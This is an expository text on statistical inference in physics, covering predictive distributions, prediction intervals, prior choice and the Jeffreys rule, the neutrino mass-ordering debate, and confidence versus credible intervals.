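Suppose an instrument has Gaussian errors with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, and gives one reading, $d$. Under a flat prior, the posterior for the true value $\mu$ is a Gaussian centred on $d$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The next reading $d'$ will miss $\mu$ by an error of its own, so the forecast has to allow for both errors. Averaging over $\mu$ adds their variances:

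$$p(d'\mid d)=\int p(d'\mid\mu)\,p(\mu\mid d)\,d\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\exp\left[-\frac{(d'-d)^2}{2\,(2\sigma^2)}\right]$$

The spread of the next reading about $d$ is $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or about $1.41\sigma$. The interval $d\pm\sigma$ has a 68 percent probability of containing the true value but only a 52 percent probability of containing the next reading. To contain the next reading with 68 percent probability, the interval has to be widened to $d\pm1.41\sigma$.

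In his lecture slides *Measurements, uncertainties and probabilistic inference/forecasting*, D'Agostini gives an example of 10,000 readings with an average of 8.1234 and a standard deviation of 0.7234. The true value is then $8.1234\pm0.0072$. One further reading should be $8.12\pm0.72$, where almost all the uncertainty comes from the scatter of single readings because the average is so well known. The average of another 10,000 readings should be $8.123\pm0.010$, with an uncertainty $\sqrt2$ times that on the true value.

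D'Agostini complains that people usually forget this factor. He quotes a textbook by Glen Cowan, which says that a reported value and its error are estimates of the centre and width of the distribution that repeated measurements would follow. A frequentist can defend the passage, because repeated averages do scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.0072. But a reader would be wrong to put the reported 8.1234 in place of the true value and expect 68 percent of new averages to fall within 0.0072 of it.

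The variance of a forecast is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance that would remain if the parameters were known, averaged over their posterior distribution. The second comes from not knowing the parameters, and it is the only part that more data reduce.

### The next count

Counts can be treated in the same way. Take the cosmic-ray detector that recorded three showers in a year. Under a flat prior for the average $\mu$, the posterior after $n$ events is $\mu^n e^{-\mu}/n!$, the same formula as the likelihood but now a genuine probability density. The probability of $k$ events in a second run of equal length is

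$$P(k\mid n)=\int_0^\infty\frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}\,\frac{\mu^n e^{-\mu}}{n!}\,d\mu=\frac{(n+k)!}{n!\,k!}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,n+k+1}}$$

because the integral of $\mu^{n+k}e^{-2\mu}$ is $(n+k)!/2^{\,n+k+1}$. After three events, an empty second run has a probability of 1/16.

| Events in the next run | Rate fixed at 3 | Averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.125 |
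| 2 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| 8 or more | 0.012 | 0.113 |

Fixing the rate at its best estimate makes a large count almost ten times less probable than averaging over the possible rates does. The error is worst when the first run records no events. The best estimate is then zero, which would make it certain that no event will ever appear. The averaged forecast gives probabilities of 1/2 for no events in the next run, 1/4 for one, 1/8 for two, and so on.

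Aničin derives this formula in *Late-Night Thoughts About the Significance of a Small Count* and considers the flat prior the only correct one. The forecast depends heavily on that choice. A prior flat in the average waiting time between showers, instead of in their rate, would raise the probability of an empty run after three events from 1/16 to 1/4.

### Prediction intervals without a prior

Frequentists do not assign probabilities to $\mu$, so they cannot average over it. Instead, they look for a combination of the past and future observations whose distribution does not depend on $\mu$. Tian and colleagues call a method for computing 95 percent prediction intervals exact if the interval contains the future observation with 95 percent probability whatever the true parameter value is, and conservative if that probability is at least 95 percent. The probability accounts for random variation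 in both the original data and the future observation.

Each reading of an instrument is the true value $\mu$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting one reading from another cancels $\mu$, so the difference has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ whatever the true value is. In 68 percent of all pairs, therefore, the second reading lies within $1.41\sigma$ of the first. A Bayesian who starts from a flat prior obtains the same interval.

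In 1935 Fisher solved the harder problem in which $\sigma$ is also unknown; the name "prediction interval" dates from 1953. If five readings have a mean $m$ and an estimated standard deviation $s$, the 68 percent interval for a sixth is $m\pm1.25s$. The naive interval $m\pm s$ would contain the sixth reading only 59 percent of the time. Tian and colleagues prove that Bayesian prediction bounds also have exact coverage here if the prior is proportional to $1/\sigma$.

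For counts, the trick is to look at how the total splits. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the counts in two equal runs with the same average $\mu$. Their total follows a Poisson formula with average $2\mu$, and dividing by it gives

$$P(X=x\mid X+Y=t)=\frac{\dfrac{\mu^x e^{-\mu}}{x!}\cdot\dfrac{\mu^{t-x}e^{-\mu}}{(t-x)!}}{\dfrac{(2\mu)^t e^{-2\mu}}{t!}}=\frac{t!}{x!\,(t-x)!}\,\frac{1}{2^t}$$

Given the total, each event was equally likely to fall in either run, whatever the rate. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic (2021)* mentions using this split as one of several ways to build prediction intervals for Poisson counts.

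Suppose the first run gives three events and a physicist wants a 95 percent upper bound on the number in the second. For each possible second count $y$, she calculates the probability that three or fewer of the $3+y$ events would fall in the first run. This probability is 0.073 for $y=9$ and 0.046 for $y=10$. She keeps the values of $y$ for which it exceeds 0.05, so her bound is 9. If the first run gives no events, the bound is 4.

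Whatever the true rate, the second count exceeds such a bound in at most 5 percent of pairs. Because counts are whole numbers, the method is usually conservative, and at a true rate of 3 the bound holds in 98 percent of pairs. If she instead treated the first count as the true rate and calculated a 95 percent bound from the Poisson formula, it would hold in only 87 percent.

### The same bound with two guarantees

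The Bayesian forecast with a flat prior gives the same upper bounds as the frequentist method. After three events, it gives a probability of 0.046 for ten or more in the next count, the same as the probability from the split, and the two probabilities are equal for every pair of counts. The lower bounds differ because the frequentist ones correspond to a prior proportional to $1/\mu$. After four events, the frequentist 95 percent lower bound on the next count is 0, while the flat prior gives 1.

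Bayesian and frequentist bounds have different meanings even when they are numerically equal. If many detectors all have a true rate of 3, those whose first run was empty will have a bound of 4, and about 18 percent of them will exceed it in the second run. The frequentist guarantee still holds because it applies to all first runs taken together, and the bound is rarely exceeded after the others. But it is not a guarantee of how reliable the bound is after an empty run in particular.

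After an empty first run, the Bayesian is 97 percent sure that the next count will be at most 4. This figure is an average over possible rates, most of them well below 3. It will match the results of many experiments only if his prior resembles the actual mixture of rates in those experiments. The mixture is known for the six boxes, so a Bayesian forecast for them has both kinds of guarantee.

The Bayesian and frequentist intervals differ when there is real prior information. Suppose a physicist believes that $\mu$ is near some value $\mu_0$, with a Gaussian uncertainty equal to the instrument's $\sigma$. After one reading $d$, her interval for the next reading is centred halfway between $\mu_0$ and $d$, with a half-width of $1.22\sigma$. The frequentist interval is centred on $d$, with a half-width of $1.41\sigma$. Her forecast is better if her belief was well founded, but worse if $\mu_0$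 was far from the true value.

### Wrong models and drifting propensities

Both guarantees assume that the model is correct. If the instrument's errors are twice as large as the physicist thinks, her 68 percent interval for the next reading will contain it only 38 percent of the time, whether the interval is Bayesian or frequentist. A larger sample does not help if every reading comes with the same wrong $\sigma$.

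Drift causes a similar problem. D'Agostini points out that a propensity may change with time, so that each observation refers to a slightly different value. If the average rate is 3 in the first run and 6 in the second, the 95 percent upper bound holds in only 85 percent of pairs of runs. Both schools can account for a known drift. If a radioactive source loses half its activity between two runs, each event in the total has a probability of 2/3, not 1/2, of belonging to the first. After three counts in the first run, the Bayesian probability of no counts in the second then rises from 1/16 to 16/81, or about 20 percent.

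Conformal prediction is a frequentist method that needs no formula for the errors. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* describes its simplest version. A physicist fits a predictor to part of the data and measures how far it misses on, say, 19 other observations. The largest miss becomes the half-width of the interval around each new prediction. If the new observation is of the same kind as the 19, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it will be the largest at most one time in 20. The intervals therefore have at least 95 percent coverage for any distribution of errors. This guarantee is an average over all new observations, however, so the intervals may be much too narrow for one type of event and too wide for another. The guarantee also fails under drift, when new observations are no longer of the same kind as the old ones.

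### Checking a model by its predictions

A forecast's accuracy depends on its model, so physicists also use forecasts to test models. In a predictive check, they ask whether the observed data look like data that the fitted model would produce. For example, if one run had three events and the next had fifteen, the forecast would have given a probability of only 0.4 percent to fifteen or more. Either something improbable happened or an assumption is wrong, perhaps that the rate was constant or that the events were independent. A frequentist who calculates the probability from how the total of 18 events splits between the two runs gets exactly the same result.

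Physicists often have no new data, so they check the model against the data they fitted it to. They draw a parameter value from the posterior, use it to simulate a data set, and compute a summary of that data set, such as the average or the largest value. They repeat this many times and find the fraction of simulated summaries that are at least as extreme as the observed one. This fraction is the posterior predictive p-value, and a small value suggests that the model fits the data poorly.

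Using the data twice makes such a check lenient. With a single count, the check cannot fail, because the rate adjusts to whatever count appeared. After three events, the forecast probability of three or more is 0.66, and after 3,000 events, the probability of 3,000 or more is just over one half. The physicist has to choose a summary that the fit does not automatically reproduce, such as how much the counts vary from run to run.

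Predictive checks are common in gravitational-wave astronomy, where physicists infer the properties of merging black holes from faint signals. Romero-Shaw, Thrane and Lasky (2022), in *When models fail*, recommend testing whether each model fits the data, because comparing two models can mislead when both fit badly.

A poor model can still pass a predictive check. *Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations (2026)* reports a test on simulated catalogues of 70 mergers, in which most of the black holes' spins pointed either along the orbital axis or directly against it. The physicists deliberately fitted the spin tilts with a curve that had only one peak. The usual check compares the tilts inferred for each merger with those the fitted curve predicts. But a noisy signal constrains the tilt only weakly, so the inferred value mostly reproduces the fitted curve, which served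 as its prior, and the check largely compares the model with itself.

They also compared the tilts that best fit each signal without any prior, and this check was always at least as good at exposing the wrong model. Fitting the curve to one part of the catalogue and checking it on the rest avoids using the data twice, but it was the least sensitive method they tried. With realistic noise from the detectors' third observing run, none of the checks revealed the error, so passing them was little evidence for the model. The same checks did reveal a misfit in the newer GWTC-4.0 catalogue of real signals, where the main spin model predicts too few black holes with large spins and too many whose spins point exactly against the orbit.

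## Where prior probabilities come from

In D'Agostini's game, the random choice of box determines the prior. A physicist who wants a posterior distribution for the rate of cosmic-ray showers has to base her prior on an earlier measurement, expert judgement or a formal rule instead. When data are scarce, this choice can change the posterior considerably.

### Earlier measurements and experienced physicists

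An earlier measurement is the least controversial source. Lyons supposes that one experiment has measured the rate of showers as $5\pm1$ a year, and that a second experiment then counts two showers in a year. The first result supplies a Gaussian prior centred on 5, and multiplying it by the likelihood gives

$$p(\mu\mid 2)\propto \mu^2e^{-\mu}\times e^{-(\mu-5)^2/2}$$

The posterior peaks at 4.45. The second count alone would have given an estimate of 2, but one year's count is a much less precise measurement than $5\pm1$. This posterior can serve as the prior for a third experiment, but whoever analysed the first experiment had no earlier result to use.

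In one example, D'Agostini bases the prior on the judgement of an experienced physicist. An experiment measures a neutrino's mass with a Gaussian error of 3.3 electron volts (eV, the unit for such masses) and gets $-5.41$ eV. The physicist knows that the mass cannot be negative and that earlier experiments would have noticed a very large one. She also knows that sensible people planned and paid for an experiment with this resolution, so they must have hoped it could detect the mass. D'Agostini expresses this vague knowledge as a prior that is flat from 0 to 30 eV, or as one that falls off gradually. The 95 percent upper limit is about 3.8 eV with the first and 3.7 eV with the second, so she doesn't have to choose between them. The argument from funding is the weakest part, since physicists also build experiments to look for things they consider unlikely.

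### Flat in which variable?

Physicists who know little about a quantity often give all its values equal prior probability, as Laplace did. But a prior that is flat in one variable is generally not flat in another. For example, the same property of an unstable particle can be described by its mean lifetime $\tau$ or its decay rate $\lambda=1/\tau$. Suppose five such particles decay after times that add up to 10 microseconds, so that the likelihood is $\lambda^5e^{-10\lambda}$. The probability that the mean lifetime exceeds 3 microseconds is then 12 percent if the prior is flat in the decay rate, but 43 percent if it is flat in the lifetime.

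The second prior, which is flat in the lifetime, is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$ in terms of the rate, so it favours slow decays. With 500 decays whose times add up to 1,000 microseconds, the two priors give median lifetimes of 1.997 and 2.005 microseconds, so the choice hardly matters. With a single decay, the second prior gives no answer, because the posterior falls off only as $1/\tau$ and the area under it is infinite.

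Cousins points out that every continuous prior is flat in some variable, so choosing a prior amounts to choosing that variable. There is usually no reason to choose the one the physicist happens to be using. For example, someone who wants to express ignorance of a neutrino's mass could make the prior flat in the mass, its square or its logarithm. Lyons doubts that anyone believes a rate is as likely to lie between $10^{500}$ and $10^{500}+0.5$ as between 0.1 and 0.6, which is what a flat prior implies. He concludes that priors describe knowledge reasonably well but ignorance less well.

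### Jeffreys's rule

Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule that would lead to the same prior whichever variable a physicist used. His rule starts from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can be expected to pick out the parameter's value. It is the average curvature of the logarithm of the likelihood:

$$I(\mu)=-\left\langle\frac{d^2\ln P(n\mid\mu)}{d\mu^2}\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all the counts $n$ that might occur. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\mu)}$. For a Poisson count, $\ln P=n\ln\mu-\mu-\ln n!$, and its second derivative is $-n/\mu^2$. The average of $n$ is $\mu$, so

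$$I(\mu)=\frac{\mu}{\mu^2}=\frac1\mu\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(\mu)\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt\mu}$$

This prior is flat in $\sqrt\mu$. Counts scatter by about $\sqrt\mu$, so an experiment can distinguish a rate of 1 from a rate of 4 roughly as well as 100 from 121. Both pairs are 1 apart in $\sqrt\mu$.

Suppose a colleague describes the same process by the average waiting time $\tau=1/\mu$. The information about $\tau$ is $I(\mu)\,(d\mu/d\tau)^2=\tau^{-3}$, so the rule gives a prior proportional to $\tau^{-3/2}$. Converting the first physicist's prior into waiting times gives the same prior, so the two agree on every probability.

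Because the rule averages over possible data, the prior depends on the apparatus. If background processes add $b$ events on average, the prior for the signal rate $\mu$ becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mu+b}$. Without background, the prior is ten times as high at $\mu=0.01$ as at $\mu=1$, but with a background of 4 events it is only 1.12 times as high. Two laboratories looking for the same rare decay would therefore start with different priors if one had better shielding. Cousins gives another example, in which a detector with Gaussian errors in a particle's mass $m$ leads to a prior flat in $m$, while one with Gaussian errors in $m^2$ leads to a prior proportional to $m$. This dependence on the apparatus makes little sense if the prior describes what someone believes about a constant of nature, because shielding a detector provides no evidence about the decay rate.

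Jeffreys noted that his rule has problems when a model has several parameters. The statisticians José Bernardo and James Berger developed "reference priors" for such models, designed to let the data influence the posterior as much as possible. The user must first put the parameters in order, and a different order can give a different prior. With a single parameter, the reference prior is the same as the Jeffreys prior.

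Statisticians often call these priors "noninformative" or "objective", but Cousins knows of no modern statistician who thinks a prior can represent complete ignorance. Dennis Lindley, a committed subjectivist, called it a mistake to interpret the Jeffreys and reference priors as representing ignorance, and Bernardo himself says that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge". Under a prior flat in $\sqrt\mu$, for instance, a rate between 0 and 1 is exactly as probable as one between 1 and 4, which is a substantive assumption. Berger defends such priors as the practical stopgap most likely to give a sensible answer for the effort involved.

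### An empty run and the mass of the Z boson

The choice of prior matters most when an experiment sees nothing. If there is no background and no events appear, the likelihood is $e^{-\mu}$. A physicist wants the 90 percent upper limit $U$, the value below which $\mu$ lies with 90 percent posterior probability. With a flat prior,

$$\int_0^U e^{-\mu}\,d\mu=1-e^{-U}=0.9\quad\Rightarrow\quad U=\ln 10=2.30$$

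With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mu}/\sqrt\mu$. Changing variables to $x=\sqrt\mu$ gives half of a Gaussian, $e^{-x^2}$. 90 percent of its area lies below $x=1.163$, so the 90 percent upper limit on $\mu$ is $U=1.163^2=1.35$.

A third candidate is $1/\mu$, which is flat in the logarithm of the rate. It has some appeal because it gives equal weight to every factor of ten and keeps the same form when the rate is replaced by the mean waiting time. But the area under $e^{-\mu}/\mu$ is infinite near zero, so no upper limit exists. A physicist could exclude rates below some tiny cutoff, but the limit would then depend on the cutoff. It is 0.18 for a cutoff of $10^{-6}$ and 0.04 for a cutoff of $10^{-12}$.

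| Prior | Limit after 0 events | After 3 events | After 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.30 | 6.68 | 114.1 |
| $1/\sqrt\mu$ (Jeffreys) | 1.35 | 6.01 | 113.5 |
| $1/\mu$ | none | 5.32 | 113.0 |

After 100 events, the three limits differ by about 1, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty of 10. Particle physicists usually use the flat prior for upper limits, against the advice of objective Bayesians. According to Cousins, they do so for its coverage, not because they think all rates are equally probable.

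At the opposite extreme, the data can overwhelm the prior. Lyons's example is the mass of the Z boson, which experiments at CERN's LEP collider measured as 91,188 MeV (million electron volts) with an uncertainty of 2 MeV. No reasonable prior varies much over so narrow a range. Replacing a prior flat in the mass with one flat in its square would move the estimate by only 0.00004 MeV. Even a prior of $90{,}000\pm1{,}000$ MeV would move it by only 0.005 MeV.

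Data cannot change a belief held with absolute certainty. Someone certain that a coin is fair will still think so after 1,000 heads in a row. But a few observations can greatly change a flat prior. Lyons imagines betting on heads against a stranger and seeing five tails in a row. If he starts with a flat prior for the coin's probability of heads, the probability that heads is at least as likely as tails falls to 1 in 64.

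### Flat priors in many dimensions

With many parameters, a prior that is flat in each of them can imply a strong belief about their combination. If a prior is flat over a ten-dimensional ball, only 1/1,024 of the probability lies within half the radius of the centre, so the prior makes it almost certain that the true point is far from the centre. Subjective priors are also hard to construct in such spaces, because people have poor intuition about them.

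Cousins reports that Joel Heinrich warned physicists in 2005 against flat priors for the means of several background processes. In a simplified case, ten processes contribute background, and a calibration run as long as the main run finds no events from any of them. With a flat prior, each mean $b$ has the posterior $e^{-b}$, which has an average of 1. The physicist therefore expects ten background events in the main run, despite having seen none. If ten events do appear, background seems to account for all of them, and a real signal could go unnoticed. If she had treated the ten processes as one with a flat prior, she would have expected one event.

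Luc Demortier exposed a different failure in 2002, in a method then common at the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago. Physicists there combined a flat prior for the signal $s$ with a Gaussian $G(\varepsilon)$, cut off at zero, for the uncertain efficiency $\varepsilon$ of the detector. In the simplest case, with no background and no events, the area under the posterior is

$$\int_0^\infty G(\varepsilon)\int_0^\infty e^{-\varepsilon s}\,ds\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^\infty\frac{G(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon=\infty$$

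The integral diverges because $G$ is not zero at $\varepsilon=0$. If the detector's efficiency might be close to zero, the signal could be enormous and still produce no events. Physicists usually evaluated the integral by computer without checking that it converged, so they got a finite answer that depended on where the program stopped integrating. With a 20 percent uncertainty on the efficiency, the Gaussian's height at zero is only about four millionths of its peak, so nothing in the output would have looked wrong.

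### Sensitivity analysis

The standard answer to such problems is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with several plausible priors and reporting how much the result changes. Bayesians of different persuasions recommend this. Bernardo considers his reference priors one part of a healthy sensitivity analysis, and the subjectivist Michael Goldstein told physicists in 2002 that sensitivity analysis is "at the heart of scientific Bayesianism". Cousins thinks Bayesian advocates in particle physics give it too little attention.

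D'Agostini considers dependence on the prior a virtue, because a conclusion ought to depend on everything a physicist knows, and because using Bayes' theorem requires her to state assumptions she would otherwise leave hidden. This argument is convincing when the prior contains real knowledge, such as the earlier measurement of $5\pm1$. It is less convincing when a formal rule supplies the prior for a run with no events, since two physicists who report upper limits of 2.30 and 1.35 may know the same things.

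### The ordering of the neutrino masses

Since 2017 physicists have been arguing about a result on neutrino masses that some attribute almost entirely to its prior. Neutrinos have three masses, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$. They change type as they travel, and from these oscillations physicists can measure the differences between the squared masses but not the masses themselves. The square of $m_2$ exceeds that of $m_1$ by about $7.5\times10^{-5}$ square electron volts. The square of $m_3$ differs from both by about $2.5\times10^{-3}$ square electron volts, but it is harder to tell whether it is larger or smaller. $m_3$ is the largest mass in the "normal" ordering and the smallest in the "inverted" ordering.

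If the lightest neutrino mass is close to zero, the three masses are about 0, 0.009 and 0.050 electron volts in the normal ordering, and 0, 0.049 and 0.050 in the inverted one. The total is therefore at least about 0.059 electron volts in the normal ordering and 0.099 in the inverted one. Cosmologists can set an upper limit on the total because massive neutrinos reduce the clustering of matter in the universe.

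Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, combined the oscillation data with a cosmological limit of 0.13 electron volts and found odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering. They assumed that all three neutrino masses came from one distribution, Gaussian in the logarithm of the mass, and averaged over its unknown centre and width. They chose logarithms because a flat prior favours the largest masses it allows. They argued that physicists who had used a flat prior to guess the electron's mass would have guessed far too high.

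This prior favours neither ordering before the oscillation data come in. Given those data, the inverted ordering requires two separately drawn masses to agree within 1.5 percent, while the normal ordering needs no such coincidence. With a single, very broad logarithmic prior, this gives odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the normal ordering. Averaging over the prior's width reduces the odds to 2.6 to 1, because a narrow distribution can easily produce three large, nearly equal masses, which fit either ordering. The cosmological limit then raises the odds to 42 to 1 by ruling out large masses.

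Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017) replied in the same month, in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"*, that almost all of this evidence came from the prior. They preferred priors that give the orderings about even odds after the oscillation data are included, so that the final odds show what cosmology adds. Earlier analyses using such priors had found odds between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. They estimated that Simpson's method would have given odds of 90 to 1 or more from the same data that gave 3 to 1.

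Both sides start from even odds, but at different stages. They disagree about whether the inverted ordering should be considered less likely because two of its masses are nearly equal. It should if the masses arose independently over a wide range, but not if some undiscovered symmetry makes two of them nearly equal. The odds of 42:1 therefore depend on an untested assumption about the origin of mass. In an earlier sensitivity analysis by Simpson and colleagues, a preference for more similar masses lowered the odds from 53:1 to 33:1 for a limit of 0.12 electron volts. But they kept the common distribution and the logarithms, which their critics later disputed.

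Later analyses confirmed how much the prior mattered. *Neutrino masses and their ordering* (2018) found that the prior could change the odds strongly under one parametrisation of the masses and hardly at all under another. A reference prior from *Objective Bayesian analysis of neutrino masses and hierarchy* (Heavens and Sellentin, 2018) gives odds of only a few to one with the cosmological limits of the time. Simpson's group reported odds ranging from 140:1 to over 2,000:1 in *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* (2022). *Neutrino mass and mass ordering* (2022) disputed this. It found that the choice of prior could change the result by a factor of up to 33, and that the evidence was moderate and came mostly from oscillations.

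Better cosmological data then changed the argument. *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape* (2025) found that data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the distribution of galaxies, moderately favoured the normal ordering. In *From Evidence to Evident*, Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026) used a DESI upper limit of 0.064 electron volts on the sum of the neutrino masses, well below the inverted ordering's minimum of 0.099. They tried four priors, logarithmic or linear in the masses and with or without a common distribution. The Bayes factor, which equals the odds if the two orderings start out equally probable, ranged from about 500 to 11,000 in favour of the normal ordering. Most of that range came from the choice between logarithmic and linear priors, but the inverted ordering was improbable under all four.

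Jimenez and colleagues take the DESI limit at face value, which is now the weak point of their analysis. They describe the cosmological likelihood for the total neutrino mass by a Gaussian centred on $-0.036$ electron volts with a standard deviation of 0.043. The smallest possible total is 3.1 standard deviations above the centre in the inverted ordering and 2.2 above it in the normal ordering. Both orderings therefore fit badly, but a Bayes factor that compares only the two does not measure how well either fits. *Less isn't more* (2026) recounts that when DESI allowed an "effective" total mass to be negative, the result was about $-0.10$ electron volts. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) excludes the inverted ordering at more than 3 standard deviations, but warns against treating this as strong evidence for the normal one, because most of the posterior lies at totals too small for either.

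The cosmological limit also depends on other choices. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds it quite sensitive to how physicists analyse the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) reports that the data cannot distinguish the orderings if dark energy changes with time. Jimenez and colleagues still obtain a Bayes factor above 40 in that case, but their cosmological likelihood is only about twice as high at the normal ordering's minimum as at the inverted ordering's, so most of that factor comes from the oscillation data and the priors.

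Oscillation experiments can test the ordering without assuming anything about how the masses arose. JUNO, a detector in southern China, observes antineutrinos from nuclear reactors about 50 kilometres away. In *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO*, Adam, Ahola and colleagues (2026) combined 207 days of its data with results from other experiments. If the inverted ordering were true, only 2 percent of such analyses would favour the normal one at least as strongly as theirs did, which physicists express as 2.1 sigma. They also found a Bayes factor of 10.2 in favour of the normal ordering, which gives it a 91 percent probability if the two orderings have equal prior probabilities. They took their priors for the mass differences from earlier measurements. These priors made little difference, because the Bayes factor is close to the ratio of the best likelihoods under the two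 orderings, which is 11.

A small measurement error could still reverse this preference. Machado and Pinheiro (2026), in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, show that the preference depends on comparing the reactor data with experiments on muon neutrinos. The two most precise muon-neutrino experiments, NOvA in the United States and T2K in Japan, favour opposite orderings when each is combined with the reactor data. Their values for the mass difference are 3.5 percent apart, which could easily be due to chance. Together, these two experiments and the reactor data alone disfavour the inverted ordering at 1.1 sigma. If NOvA had found T2K's value, the same combination would disfavour the normal ordering at 1.7 sigma.

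Stronger evidence comes from neutrinos that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. *Lessons from the first JUNO results* (2026) reports that including these neutrinos in a global fit raised the likelihood ratio in favour of the normal ordering from about 10 to about 110. In *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments*, Jin, Argüelles and colleagues (2026) combined data from three atmospheric detectors and excluded the inverted ordering at 3.3 sigma, or 3.9 sigma with JUNO included. Neither result depends on a prior for the neutrino masses.

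## Confidence intervals, credible intervals and upper limits

Physicists usually report a measurement as a range or a limit with a percentage attached. Neyman devised confidence intervals in the 1930s to avoid the need for a prior, so the percentage on a confidence interval is how often the method would produce a range containing the true value. For a Bayesian credible interval, it is the posterior probability that the parameter lies in the range.

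### Neyman's construction

Lyons explains the method with a single radioactive decay, from which a physicist wants to estimate the mean lifetime $\tau$. The probability that a particle survives beyond a time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$. Before taking data, the physicist chooses a range of decay times for each possible value of $\tau$, with a total probability of 68 percent. This range is called the acceptance interval. If she leaves out the earliest 16 percent of decays and the latest 16 percent, it runs from $0.173\tau$ to $1.84\tau$. For a lifetime of 5 microseconds, the interval is 0.86 to 9.2 microseconds.

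Suppose the particle then decays after 2.0 microseconds. She keeps every lifetime whose acceptance interval includes 2.0 microseconds. For example, she keeps a lifetime of 5 microseconds but rejects a lifetime of 1 microsecond, because its acceptance interval ends at 1.84 microseconds. Her 68 percent confidence interval is the range of lifetimes she keeps, from $2.0/1.84$ to $2.0/0.173$, or 1.1 to 11.6 microseconds.

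Whatever the true lifetime is, the decay time has a 68 percent probability of falling in that lifetime's acceptance interval. When it does, the true lifetime is among the values she keeps. Her method therefore has 68 percent coverage, meaning that 68 percent of such experiments give an interval that contains the true lifetime.

The proof works for any choice of acceptance intervals, as long as the data do not influence the choice. To set an upper limit on the lifetime, she treats only early decays as extreme. Her 90 percent upper limit is then 19 microseconds, the lifetime for which a decay within 2.0 microseconds has a probability of 10 percent.

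Counts complicate this slightly, because the probabilities of whole-number counts rarely add up to exactly 68 percent. By convention, physicists include enough counts to reach at least 68 percent, so the intervals contain the true value more often than stated. For the three cosmic-ray showers, the central 68 percent interval runs from 1.37 to 5.92 a year. If the true rate is 3 a year, such intervals contain it 87 percent of the time. Cousins uses the likelihood to get a shorter, approximate interval of 1.58 to 5.08, but intervals made this way contain a true rate of 3 only 62 percent of the time.

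### The interval in hand

The 68 percent is a property of the method, and it does not measure how confident the physicist should be that the true lifetime lies between 1.1 and 11.6 microseconds. When we say that the interval contains $\tau$ with probability 0.68, the endpoints are random and $\tau$ is fixed. Cousins suggests that Neyman could have prevented much confusion by choosing the name "coverage intervals".

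An example from the statistician B. L. Welch, which Cousins retells, shows how much confidence and credible intervals can differ. An instrument gives two readings, each equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the true value. The midpoint of the readings plus or minus 0.22 is a valid 68 percent confidence interval. But if the readings are 0.6 apart, the true value must lie within 0.2 of the midpoint, so the interval is certain to contain it. If the readings almost coincide, the interval contains the true value only 44 percent of the time. A physicist can tell these cases apart by looking at the readings, but the stated confidence level is 68 percent in both.

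Frequentists can fix this by calculating coverage only among experiments whose readings are equally far apart. The interval's half-width then shrinks from 0.34 for identical readings to 0.14 for readings 0.6 apart, with 68 percent coverage in every case. However, over all experiments together, this method is less powerful at rejecting wrong values than the best alternatives. In most real problems, it is also less obvious which experiments to group together.

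### Credible intervals

A Bayesian obtains an interval by cutting off the ends of the posterior distribution. For the particle that decayed after 2.0 microseconds, a prior flat in the decay rate gives a central 68 percent credible interval of 0.61 to 2.8 microseconds. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true lifetime lies in this range with 68 percent probability. The same posterior gives only a 54 percent probability that the lifetime lies in the confidence interval, 1.1 to 11.6 microseconds.

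This credible interval has poor coverage: if physicists repeated the experiment with the same prior, their 68 percent intervals would contain the true lifetime only 46 percent of the time, whatever that lifetime was. A prior proportional to $1/\tau$ gives exactly the confidence interval, so the resulting interval has the right coverage. For counts, no single prior reproduces both ends of the confidence interval. With three showers, a flat prior gives 2.09 to 5.92, which matches only the upper end, and a prior proportional to $1/\mu$ gives 1.37 to 4.64, which matches only the lower end.

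Physicists also have to choose which 68 percent interval to report. Lyons notes that some prefer the shortest, but the shortest interval for the lifetime does not correspond to the shortest interval for the decay rate.

### The dog, the hunter and the Higgs boson

A confidence interval can safely be read as a credible interval under two conditions, which D'Agostini illustrates with a story about a dog (the measurement) and a hunter (the true value). The hunter must have been equally likely to be anywhere, which corresponds to a flat prior. The dog must have no favourite direction, which corresponds to symmetric errors whose size does not depend on the true value. For a Gaussian reading $x$ with known error $\sigma$, $x\pm\sigma$ is then both the 68 percent confidence interval and the 68 percent credible interval.

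His example of a prior that is not flat is the one for the energy of a cosmic ray, since low-energy rays are much more common than high-energy ones. Suppose that, over the relevant range, the number of rays falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for every increase of $\sigma$ in energy. A reading of $x$ is then more likely to come from a weaker ray that the instrument overestimated than from a stronger one that it underestimated. The most probable energy is $x-\sigma$, and the interval $x\pm\sigma$ has only a 48 percent probability of containing the true energy. A frequentist can agree, since the energies of cosmic rays have real frequencies. The interval contains the true energy for 68 percent of rays of a given energy, but for only 48 percent of rays that give the same reading.

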